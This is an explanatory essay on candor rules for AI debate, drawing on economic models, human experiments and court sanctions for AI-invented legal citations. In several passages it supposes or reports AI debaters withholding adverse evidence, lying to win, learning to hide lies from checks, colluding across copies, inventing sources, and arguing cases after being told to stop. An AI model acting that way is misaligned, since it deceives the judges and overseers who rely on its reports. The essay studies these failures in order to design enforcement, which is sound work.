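The case for candor rules has so far rested on court decisions and invented examples. Economists have studied when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who want a particular decision, and other researchers have tested parts of the answer in experiments with people. Their work supports a ban on false statements fairly strongly. It supports a duty to disclose under narrower conditions, mainly when the judge would otherwise infer nothing from an advocate's silence.

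### When advocates can't lie

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in its model supply verifiable information, so they can withhold information but cannot pass off a false claim as true.

Under these conditions a judge may not need a second party. Suppose the lasting fall in traffic is 0, 6, 12 or 18 per cent, and the debater for the charge knows which and can prove it. If the fall is 18 per cent, the debater will prove it, so a judge who hears nothing can rule out 18. A debater that knows the fall is 12 per cent then does better to prove it than to leave the judge guessing between 12, 6 and 0. The same is true of 6 per cent, so silence can only mean 0. But the judge has to know that the debater has the figure and which side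 it favors, and she has to assume the worst when it says nothing. The city's judge can't reason this way, because she doesn't know that anybody has measured traffic in the third year.

An opponent can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication. Suppose she believes the latest figure that anyone proves, and the true fall is 6 per cent. While she believes it is 18, the debater against the charge gains by proving 6, and while she believes it is 0, the debater for the charge does. Any mistake she makes gives the side it hurts a reason to correct it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. In general, though, competition alone does not protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, and in some settings she also needs a healthy suspicion of the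 parties.

AI debaters have opposed interests, and an enforced ban on knowing falsehoods brings their claims closer to being verifiable. But the argument also requires each debater to have the evidence that would correct the judge, and in the city's debate the opponent has not found Study B. A duty to disclose can make up for evidence that an opponent lacks.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call communication cheap talk when lying carries no penalty and the listener can't check the message. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The closer their interests are, the more precise the message can be. When their interests are too far apart, the receiver learns nothing.

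A debater has the least informative kind of interest, because it benefits from the same verdict whatever the truth is. If the debater for the charge would say that the fall in traffic lasted whether or not it did, the judge learns nothing from hearing it. Adding an opponent who would always say that the fall faded doesn't help, because the judge hears the same two statements whatever happened to traffic. In theory she should ignore both and rely on what she already thought.

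Real debates fall somewhere between Milgrom and Roberts's model and Crawford and Sobel's. Debaters give reasons as well as assertions, and a judge can check some of the reasons herself. Shared documents and penalties for falsehood bring a debate closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model.

### What silence tells the judge

If a debater has a duty to disclose, the judge can learn from the debater's silence. Suppose the judge thinks the traffic gain is equally likely to fade or to last. If it fades, the debater for the charge has an 80% chance of holding proof, such as Study B, which the opponent never finds. If it lasts, the debater has nothing to disclose. In 100 such debates, the gain fades in 50, and the debater holds proof in 40 of those.

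| Debater discloses its proof | Proof disclosed | Silence, gain fades | Silence, gain lasts | Chance of fading after silence | Judge's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 50 | 50 | 1/2 | 50 per cent |
| Half the time | 20 | 30 | 50 | 3/8 | 70 per cent |
| Always | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1/6 | 90 per cent |

When the debater always obeys, the gain fades in 10 of the 60 silent debates, so the chance of fading after silence is 10/60. The judge benefits from the 40 disclosures, but she also learns something from the 60 silent debates, because a debater that had found proof would have mentioned it.

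She learns this only if she is right about how often debaters obey. Suppose the city loses three times as much from adopting a charge whose effect fades as it gains from adopting a lasting one. She should adopt the charge only if the chance of fading is below a quarter. If debaters always obey, she adopts it after every silence. The 50 good decisions gain 50 and the 10 bad ones lose 30, for a net gain of 20. If debaters obey only half the time and she still trusts them completely, she adopts it 80 times. The 50 good decisions gain 50, but the 30 bad ones lose 90, for a net loss of 40. With no duty, she would put the chance at one half and reject the charge every time, for a result of zero. A duty of candor can therefore be worse than no duty if debaters obey it only half the time and the judge trusts them completely.

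The benefit of the duty also depends on how the judge interprets silence. Suppose the gain lasts in 50 of 100 debates and fades in the rest. A three-year study exists whether or not the gain lasted, and the debater for the charge has found it with probability 0.8. Without a duty, the debater shows a favourable study and hides an unfavourable one, so it says nothing in 60 debates, and the gain fades in 50 of those. A sceptical judge infers from silence that the gain probably faded and is right in 90 of the 100 debates. A naive judge who treats silence as uninformative has to guess in those 60 and is right in about 70 of the 100. With the duty, both judges see the study in 80 debates and guess in 20, so each is right in about 90. In this example the duty raises the naive judge to the sceptic's level. It does not make the sceptic right more often, but she is certain in 80 debates instead of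 40.

Real judges may be closer to the naive one. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) reports a large number of experiments, including national surveys, on whether people trust factual claims more when told that the speaker made them in court or before Congress. This rarely made a significant difference. The experiments tested statements, not silence, but people who don't trust a speaker more for being under oath may not draw subtle conclusions from what a speaker under a duty of candor leaves out. If so, debaters who have searched for adverse findings and found none should say so, so that the judge doesn't have to infer it from their silence. A false statement of that kind would also break the ban on falsehoods.

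### Two advocates or one investigator?

A judge could investigate alone, as judges in inquisitorial legal systems do, instead of listening to two partisans. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Hyun Song Shin modeled both procedures and found the adversarial one strictly better, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator hold silence against the party more likely to have evidence.

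A simplified example with the same chance of finding a three-year study shows how. The debater for the charge finds the study with probability 0.8 and its opponent with probability 0.4, and each reveals it only if it helps their side. A judge working alone finds it with probability 0.6, the average of the two. When she finds nothing, she has to guess, so she is right 80 per cent of the time. If she hears the debaters instead and both are silent, she can reason that the debater for the charge would probably have found evidence that the gain lasts if there were any. In 100 debates, the gain lasts and nobody shows it in 10, and the gain fades and nobody shows it in 30. If she concludes from silence that the gain fades, she is right in 90 of the 100 debates. It therefore makes sense to rule against the debater that had the better chance of finding evidence when neither produces any on a disputed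 fact. In this example, the advantage disappears if the two debaters are equally informed.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached a less favourable result for advocates. In their model, partisans produce only their most favourable evidence, and the court's estimate depends on the difference between these extremes, whereas a neutral investigator averages a sample. Suppose seven studies put the lasting fall in traffic at 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 16 per cent. A judge who hears only the lowest and highest figures and takes their midpoint concludes that the fall is 10 per cent, but the average of all seven is 7. A duty to disclose would help here, because the debater citing 16 per cent would have to mention the studies that contradict it.

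But the extremes are sometimes a better guide than the average. If studies were spread evenly between two limits, the midpoint between the highest and lowest would usually be closer to the true middle. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither regime is always better, because the parties have better information but the investigator is neutral.

In a 1999 paper, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for having advocates. They argued that it is hard to use pay to motivate one neutral person to search for reasons on both sides, because success on one side cancels success on the other. Suppose the city already has a charge and can raise it, lower it or leave it alone. A search for good reasons to raise it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, as does a search for good reasons to lower it. If the city finds good reasons on both sides or on neither, it leaves the charge alone.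 Nobody can see how hard anyone searches, so pay has to depend on the decision.

An investigator who earns $1,000 whenever the charge changes can expect $400 from one search. Making both searches gives a 48 per cent chance that exactly one succeeds, so the second search adds only $80. An investigator who has already found reasons to raise the charge would do better not to look for reasons to lower it. Suppose the city instead hires two advocates, each of whom earns $1,000 only if the charge moves their way. If both search, each can expect $240, and an advocate who doesn't search gets nothing. If a search takes $200 worth of effort, both advocates search, but the investigator stops after one.

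The same rewards also give advocates a reason to hide whatever hurts their case. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument therefore supports rewarding debaters for winning, to make them search, but it does not solve the problem in Study B. The argument also gives reason to worry that a lone AI adviser, if rewarded when people act on its recommendation, may learn to stop searching once it has found a clear case.

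### Do partisans search harder?

Monroe Freedman, a defender of client confidences, wrote that the adversary system makes it most likely that all the relevant facts "will be ferreted out". *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this claim on 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. A man had been knocked down by his friend and then stabbed the friend with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was justified self-defence.

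The students had five chances to buy facts, each fact costing more than the one before, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The others were neutral, and the researchers asked them to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student learned whether the other lawyer was partisan or neutral. The researchers controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

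Partisans searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. When 25 per cent of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought about 25 to 28 facts on average, compared with about 19 to 22 for neutral lawyers. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mixture they had found. The table shows the facts the judge received from both lawyers combined.

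| Facts found that favour one side | Both lawyers neutral | That side's lawyer partisan, the other neutral | Both lawyers partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | About 25 per cent | About 33 per cent | About 36 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 50 per cent | About 60 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| 75 per cent | About 75 per cent | About 88 per cent | About 64 per cent |

When both lawyers were partisans, a weak case looked stronger than it was, mostly because the lawyer with the weaker case bought more facts. A lawyer with 25 per cent of the facts in their favour bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful, while a lawyer with 75 per cent in their favour bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. If both sides present only the helpful facts, the weaker side supplies about 35 per cent of what the judge hears, compared with 25 per cent if both had bought the same number.

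Lind and colleagues thought this bias towards the weaker side could be useful. It softens the error when the facts found happen to be unrepresentative, but it hides the full strength of the better case when they are accurate. Partisans did not bring the judge more information, since every arrangement produced about 18 to 20 different facts.

The neutral lawyers behaved much as debaters would if they fully obeyed a broad duty to disclose. The mixed arrangement illustrates how one debater's candor can mislead the judge if the opponent isn't candid too, because the partisan's side then looks stronger than it is, whatever the facts. But no judge reached a verdict in the experiment, so it shows what information was presented but not whether anyone decided better.

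*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first appeared in 2000) compared how well the two procedures revealed hidden facts. A neutral questioner did better when one party held a damaging fact and the other had no inkling of it, but letting the parties question each other did better when the other party had some clue. The opponent in the city's debate has no clue about Study B, which is the situation in which the adversarial procedure did worse. Sharing the debaters' document logs would give the opponent a clue.

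### Do competing experts help without penalties or checks?

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested whether people can learn from two experts with opposite interests. Their 324 participants answered maths problems from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers, gaining 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who did not, and the other's payments were the reverse. The other participants knew about these payments but not which expert had which. Each expert could tell the truth or lie.

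According to the theory of cheap talk, the participants should have ignored the experts. With no extra rules, competing experts made a correct answer about 14 percentage points more likely, though this could be due to chance. But participants did about 37 points better when both experts happened to tell the truth. They seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, which was a good rule because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

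The researchers then added rules. In some sessions, experts paid a penalty for every lie. In others, the researchers checked the statements, either always or half the time, and silently replaced any lie with the correct answer. In a third kind, experts had up to three turns to give reasons and reply to each other, and participants read the transcript.

| Rule | Change in experts' chance of telling the truth, against competition alone | Change in participants' chance of a right answer, against having no experts |
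|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 points | +56 points |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 points | +51 points |
| Certain check, no penalty | +22 points (may be chance) | +54 points |
| Check half the time, no penalty | +5 points (may be chance) | +23 points |
| Check half the time, $1 penalty if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 points (may be chance) | +44 points |

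Checking without a penalty had little effect on honesty, but a small penalty had a large effect. This is encouraging for a ban on false statements, though the researchers already knew every answer and could punish every lie in the penalty sessions. Money alone also doesn't explain why the $1 penalty worked so well, since a lie that led two of the usual 11 participants from the right answer to the wrong one gained the dishonest expert $2. Some experts may have disliked lying, or expected nobody to believe their lies. A debater trained only to win might not share that dislike of lying.

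In the exchange of reasons, which is closest to an AI debate, the expert who wanted people to answer correctly always told the truth and the other always lied, but readers still did much better than people working alone. Readers can test a reason given for an answer to a maths problem. Debate can therefore help even when one side lies throughout, provided the honest side can give reasons the judge can follow.

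*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) uses the same experiments to compare participants with high and low maths scores. Competing statements alone did not bring the weaker participants up to the level of the stronger ones, but adding penalties, checks and exchanged reasons did. These additions did less to close the gap between hard and easy problems, and people still did significantly worse on the hard ones after an exchange of reasons. For AI debate, this is better evidence that such measures can help weaker judges than that they can overcome the difficulty of a question.

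In another experiment, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari gave two senders with opposed interests the same information and let them misreport it at a cost. Decision-makers who heard privately from both senders did no better than those who heard from only one, and the senders were worse off. The cost of lying did not make competition helpful, whereas penalties did in Boudreau and McCubbins's sessions. This may be because a sender who expects an opponent to exaggerate has more reason to exaggerate too. Designers should therefore test a penalty in the debate they plan to run rather than assume that any penalty will work.

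### Does admitting a weakness persuade?

Advocates would not need a duty to admit weaknesses if doing so helped them win. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention opposing arguments. On average, two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answered the opposing arguments and slightly less persuasive when they did not.

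The lawyers' rule on adverse authority fits this pattern well, because a lawyer who has cited a damaging decision is allowed to then argue against it. The debater for the charge might even gain by saying, "The fall had shrunk to 6 per cent by the third year, but the money raised still pays for better buses." Training to win could teach a debater to volunteer such points whenever it has a good reply.

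When a debater has no good reply to an unfavorable finding, disclosing it loses votes, so the debater will learn to withhold such findings. These are often the findings the judge most needs. A duty of candor therefore makes the most difference where self-interest would not lead debaters to disclose, and evidence that candor persuades on average is a poor reason to leave disclosure up to them.

Answering objections may make a message more credible whichever side it supports, so a debater with the wrong answer can use the technique just as well as one with the right answer. Judges may therefore be persuaded without becoming more accurate. If the rules require both debaters to disclose, neither gets special credit for it, but if only one discloses, verdicts may change partly because that debater seems frank.

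### What experiments on AI debaters leave open

The best-known studies of AI debate did not compare debaters who had a duty to disclose with debaters who had none. In the 2024 experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues, software marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the source text, which the judge could not read. This is a check in Boudreau and McCubbins's sense, but it shows only that a quotation is genuine, and a debater can still leave out the next paragraph. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared two formats, debate and consultancy, rather than two standards of candor. Costello and colleagues instructed a persuading model to be truthful, which was a candor rule of a sort, but the model had no opponent.

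The calculation about silence suggests a design for a direct test. In only some debates, researchers could give the debater for the charge a damaging study that the opponent doesn't have. Half the debaters would have a duty to disclose, and half the judges would know which rule applied. If judges who don't know about the duty benefit from it as much as those who do, the benefit comes from the disclosures themselves. If only the informed judges improve in debates where the debater had nothing to disclose, they are also learning from silence. The researchers should ask judges for the probability that the gain will fade, since a yes or no answer would hide misplaced trust.

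Better verdicts may matter even more in training than in a single debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, modelled debaters that have to learn the judge's standard from verdicts over many questions, whereas earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters already knew how the judge would rule. Lechner and colleagues counted how often a debater proposes the wrong answer while learning, and then allowed some verdicts to be mistaken.

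A few wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage in this model. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a correct answer after each attempt, 20 corrupted answers add roughly 20 mistakes plus a smaller amount. In some debate problems, the number of mistakes grows with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the number of mistakes the learner would make with a perfect judge. If the learner would make 5 mistakes with a perfect judge, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to something like 100. This is a worst case from a mathematical model, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in real training, but it gives developers a reason to care about omissions that seem minor in any one debate.

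Lechner and colleagues also constructed cases in which rival debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating opponent still raises counter-arguments, in good faith, to help the judge reach the correct conclusion. This resembles a very broad duty of candor. But it gives up the rivalry that made Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search for evidence, and Lechner and colleagues' model doesn't include the effort of searching. Two copies of one AI model that stop competing might also agree on a mistake that neither has any reason to expose.

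### Facts can be checked, weights cannot

All this theory assumes that there is a fact to find out. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, competition leads the judge to the truth because the evidence supports only one figure. If the judge thinks that traffic fell by 18 per cent in the third year, the opponent can prove that it fell by 6 per cent. But if she thinks that a burden on poorer drivers matters twice as much as a cut in traffic, neither debater can prove that it should matter three times as much. Both can sway her, and her final opinion may depend on which of them argues better or speaks last.

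Boudreau and McCubbins's participants could test a reason by doing the math, but a judge can test a reason about fairness only against her other convictions. This is still a real test, because if she thinks water should cost everyone the same, the debater for the charge can ask her why roads are different. But two judges with different convictions can test the same argument this way and reach different conclusions, and penalties for lying won't resolve that disagreement.

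A duty to disclose can still change many decisions about values, because people's values determine which facts matter to them. Suppose ten judges each have a smallest lasting fall in traffic that they think would justify the burden on poorer drivers: 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 per cent. If they believe the fall of 18 per cent lasted, nine will vote for the charge. Once they hear about Study B, three will. The duty has changed six votes without changing how much any judge cares about poorer drivers.

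It has also left the judges divided three to seven, and the studies don't show which group is right. Counting votes would therefore be a bad way to measure whether the duty worked. If all ten judges had thresholds below 6 per cent, they would vote for the charge with or without Study B, though they would be much better informed with it. Researchers who test candor rules on questions like the city's should score judges' beliefs about the traffic and report the votes separately.

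## Who would catch an AI debater that broke the rules?

If debaters obey a duty of candor only half the time, a judge who fully trusts them to obey it can end up worse off than if there were no duty. The rules therefore need someone to enforce them. Lawyers answer to their opponents, judges and disciplinary bodies, and they have reputations to protect. Since 2023, lawyers have put that system to a hard test by filing court papers that cite decisions invented by AI.

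### How courts enforce candor

The opponent is often the first to notice a violation. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over an injury used ChatGPT to find supporting decisions, and their brief cited six that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers could not find them and told the court. When Judge P. Kevin Castel asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers vouched for the decisions and supplied text that ChatGPT had also invented. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

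Sometimes the judge finds the problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal court in Delaware that itself discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers responsible.

Castel relied on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11. Anyone who signs a paper filed in a federal civil case certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing it. An opponent who wants the judge to punish a breach must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper. A sanction may go no further than needed to deter a repeat. In New York's federal courts, judges who act without a request from the opponent must also find bad faith.

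Penalties can still be severe. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a defence lawyer cited 60 decisions in one brief, 14 of which did not exist. He kept filing false citations after the judge warned him. She entered judgment against his client without a trial, and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who reported the problem.

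State disciplinary bodies can also suspend or disbar lawyers. Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day and required him to serve 90 days of it. He had found out before a hearing that he had cited fake cases, but he did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with a barrister who had cited five non-existent decisions in a housing case. The council her client was suing had pointed out that it couldn't find them, and her side dismissed this as a few citation errors. The judges concluded that she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They referred her to her regulator but did not start proceedings for contempt of court. They also warned that guidance alone would not stop lawyers from misusing AI.

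### When carelessness becomes dishonesty

A lawyer who files an invented decision without checking it has made a false statement of law, but not knowingly. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the filing as a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a failure of candor when the lawyer learns, or has strong reason to believe, that the decision is fake and keeps relying on it. Castel based his sanctions on how Mata's lawyers behaved after others had questioned their citations.

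Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers must reasonably understand what an AI tool can and can't do, and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They must correct errors before filing, including any failure to cite controlling authority. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that lawyers can't delegate candor to AI or let an AI system file documents on its own.

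Rule 11 covers carelessness as well as lying, because it requires a reasonable inquiry. In *Mercante v. Tarzia* (2026), a defence lawyer admitted using AI to find cases and not checking them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), the judge found a violation but imposed no sanction. The magistrate judge had already warned him that he would face sanctions if he did it again.

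The boundary between competence and candor may be shifting. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), the State Bar of California has proposed amending the candor rule to require lawyers to verify citations. A lawyer who didn't check would then breach that rule even if they didn't know anything was false.

A duty to check makes even more sense for AI debaters, because models invent sources without any settled view about whether those sources exist. Suppose the debater for the traffic charge cites a "Study D" that doesn't exist. A ban on knowing falsehoods might not cover this, but a rule that debaters may cite only documents they have opened would, and software could enforce that rule by checking the log.

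### How often does anyone pay?

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best record of invented citations, an online database of court decisions. It includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Demir counted 2,203 in October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,293.

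Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of these entries (about 20 per cent) and an order to pay money in 158 (27 per cent). The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, including both fines and the other side's legal fees.

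These figures show what courts do once they find a problem, but not how often breaches go unpunished, because nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed. They also can't show whether sanctions deter breaches. Cases have multiplied despite the penalties, but so has the use of AI. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints cited by Williams, the share that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in 2026.

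Citing an invented decision is one of the easiest breaches to prove, since anyone with a legal database can check whether the decision exists. Courts probably punish lawyers much less often for hiding a real adverse decision, because it is hard to prove that the lawyer knew of it.

Sometimes the opponent and the judge both fail to catch a violation. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in Hannah Payne's case in Georgia. The state's highest court threw out the trial court's order and barred a lawyer from appearing before it for six months.

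### The same enforcers in an AI debate

Each enforcer in a courtroom has a rough counterpart in AI debate, and each counterpart has a weakness.

| In court | In an AI debate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing lawyer | Opposing debater | May share the liar's blind spots, or make false accusations |
| Judge or clerk who looks up citations | Software that compares claims with their sources | Can't see what a debater left out |
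| Evidence of what the lawyer knew | Answers that a copy with no assigned side gives outside the debate | Unhelpful where the model's answers vary |
| Fines and suspension | Lost reward in training | Reaches only the lies that the other checks find |
| Reputation with judges | The model's record over many debates | Two copies of one model share the same record |

The opposing debater has a reason to look for lies, because exposing one may win the debate. But training also rewards it for false accusations that the judge believes. The judge therefore needs a way to settle accusations. When the accusation concerns a claim about a document, the simplest way is to show her the passage.

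Software could check the citations in every debate, whereas no court has the staff to check them in every case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI models as citation checkers in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They inserted errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from real court briefs and added 300 statements by AI models about what courts had decided. The errors ranged from citing decisions that don't exist to citing decisions that don't support the point. The best of five models, a version of GPT-5 that could search legal databases, found 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score, which also falls when a checker raises false alarms, was only 55.0 per cent. This implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false, though some may have been real mistakes in the original briefs. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

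Newer models may be better at checking, but this result is a reason not to punish debaters because of one automatic alarm. A traffic debate may also be easier to check than a legal brief. GPT-5 failed in some cases because it couldn't open legal records, whereas the city's software would have every document in the debaters' logs.

Proving that a source exists isn't enough. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, somebody cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. To study whether models can tell when no source supports a claim, Demir used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a decision whose summary had been removed, and asked models to pick the missing summary from a list. For 1,670 passages, he took the right answer off the list and offered "none of these" as an option. On those passages, six language models picked a wrong summary between 38 and 86 per cent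 of the time.

Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, called Jev, picked a wrong summary in 30 per cent of the cases where the right one was missing from the list. But it answered "none of these" in 26 per cent of the cases where the right summary was there. When an answer was accepted only if two different kinds of model agreed, and the other cases were sent to a person, the best language model's wrong citations fell by half. A city could check its debaters' sources in the same way.

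This kind of check would not find Study B. Williams distinguishes errors in a document, which a reader can compare with the record, from omissions, which leave nothing to compare. A lawyer who wants to know whether AI missed a decision has to redo the research. In a debate, shared document logs would make this easier.

Reputation is probably the hardest form of enforcement to reproduce. A lawyer caught lying will face the same judge again, but an AI debater stops running when the debate ends, and developers often replace models within a year. A model's record could still help people choose which model to run. It would help the city's judge much less, because two copies of one model have the same record, so it can't help her choose between them. If she saw that the model was honest in 99 per cent of debates, she might trust a doubtful claim more than its evidence deserved.

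Nobody signs for an AI debater's claims, either. Restrepo and colleagues point out that an AI tool has no legal agency, so the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it whichever tool wrote the draft. The city could likewise name an official or company that must answer for false claims in its debates. Someone who could lose money or a job would then have a reason to make the checks work.

### How large must a penalty be?

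Suppose a win is worth 100 points to a debater, and a lie raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The lie is then worth 10 points on average. If the checks catch one lie in five, a penalty costs the debater a fifth of its size on average. It must therefore exceed 50 points, half the value of a win, before lying stops paying. More generally, lying doesn't pay if

penalty > (increase in the chance of winning × value of a win) ÷ chance of catching the lie.

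| Share of lies caught | Penalty needed if a lie adds 10 percentage points | Penalty needed if a lie adds 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than 20 | More than 60 |
| 1 in 5 | More than 50 | More than 150 |
| 1 in 20 | More than 200 | More than 600 |

The same arithmetic suggests that fines alone can't deter a dishonest lawyer. If winning a case is worth $30,000 to the lawyer, a lie that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning is worth $3,000. If one lie in five is caught, the fine would have to exceed $15,000, five times the median sum in Charlotin's American cases. The rest of the deterrence has to come from the threat of suspension and judges' lasting distrust. Most lawyers who filed invented citations were probably careless, though, and gained the time they saved by not checking.

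Forfeiting the debate is not a sufficient penalty for lying. Suppose checks catch a lying debater in one debate out of five, and lying raises its chance of winning the others by ten percentage points. A debater that would win 50 per cent of its debates honestly would win 48 per cent by lying, so it does slightly better to be honest. But a debater with a weaker case, which would win only 10 per cent honestly, would win 16 per cent by lying. With these numbers, forfeiture deters only debaters whose honest chance of winning is above 40 per cent. A debater with a weak case would probably lose anyway, so deterring it takes a further penalty.

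Forfeiture would also be a bad way to decide the city's question. If the council rejects the charge because the debater supporting it told one lie, the council has based its traffic policy on a debater's conduct. The trademark defendant lost its case over its lawyer's citations, which is harsh even when the lawyer represents only one company. In a policy debate, it would be better to strike the false claim, tell the judge why, and reduce the debater's reward in training as a penalty.

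High penalties hurt honest debaters when the checks make mistakes. Suppose the checks wrongly flag one honest claim in 50. The penalty must then rise to about 56 points, because honest claims now risk a penalty too. An honest debater that makes 30 claims would lose about 33 points per debate on average, a third of the value of a win, and would soon learn to make fewer claims. A person or a second checker should therefore confirm an alarm before any penalty applies, at least until false alarms are rare.

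The penalty should also depend on what the debater does next. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Rule 11 gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged paper, but a similar grace period would work badly in a debate, because a debater that could take back any lie after a challenge would risk nothing by lying. A better rule would waive the penalty only when the debater corrects itself before anyone objects. The debater that misread Study C could then admit its mistake without a penalty.

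Small penalties made Boudreau and McCubbins's volunteers more honest, but penalties in training may teach AI debaters to hide their lies better rather than tell fewer.

### Can a model follow a profession's rules?

Enforcement is easier if debaters understand the rules. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested twelve language models on 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The researchers took the correct answers from professional codes, which give the same value different meanings. For example, a doctor may sometimes withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer owes honesty first to the court. Each model answered every scenario ten times, and three AI judges graded the answers.

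The models recommended the right action 95.9 per cent of the time on average. They gave the profession's own reason for it much less often, with shares ranging from 25.6 per cent for Gemma 2 27B to 76.9 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Many of the other answers appealed to a general principle such as honesty.

A general principle often leads to the same action as a professional rule, so acting for the wrong reason may do little harm. The risk is greater when the rule is specific to the profession. Ordinary honesty wouldn't lead a lawyer to volunteer an adverse decision but stay silent about an adverse witness. A debater that had learned only to be honest might disclose too much or too little under a rule like that, depending on the question.

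The evidence on law is thin. Only five scenarios tested honesty in law, and none involved an exception to the rule. The models scored 99.1 per cent on those five, but no lawyer had checked the scenarios or the answers. The grading is also uncertain, since one of the three AI judges found the correct professional reason in 28.9 per cent of answers and another found it in 50.6 per cent.

In a separate experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied how serious the consequences were while keeping the same rule. The models chose the right action 93.7 per cent of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low. In the medical honesty scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, always acted correctly when the stakes were high but did so only 8.8 per cent of the time when they were low. A debater with the same tendency might disclose Study B but leave out smaller corrections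 that the rules also require.

The larger gap is that a model may recommend an action but not take it. None of these models was trying to win anything, and a lawyer who can recite Rule 3.3 in an exam may still break it in court. Demir cites a study of legal argument in which researchers told models to stop if the facts gave no basis for a case, and most argued anyway. Researchers could close part of this gap by running the same scenarios inside debates, where following the rule would lose the model votes.

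### Law as a source of rules for AI

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers use law in three ways. AI systems could obey the legal rules that would apply to a person doing the same task, for instance by making no fraudulent claims when they sell something. They could use lawyers' methods to interpret a vague rule in a new situation. Designers could also use legal concepts as models for arrangements of trust and cooperation. Basing an AI debater's duties on lawyers' duties of candor and advocacy is an example of this third use.

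The main argument is about legitimacy. Companies write most of the principles that AI systems now follow, with little public input. In a democracy, legislatures and courts make law through public procedures that people can challenge and change. Kolt and colleagues don't think law will solve every problem of AI conduct, and describe it as a minimum that other methods can build on.

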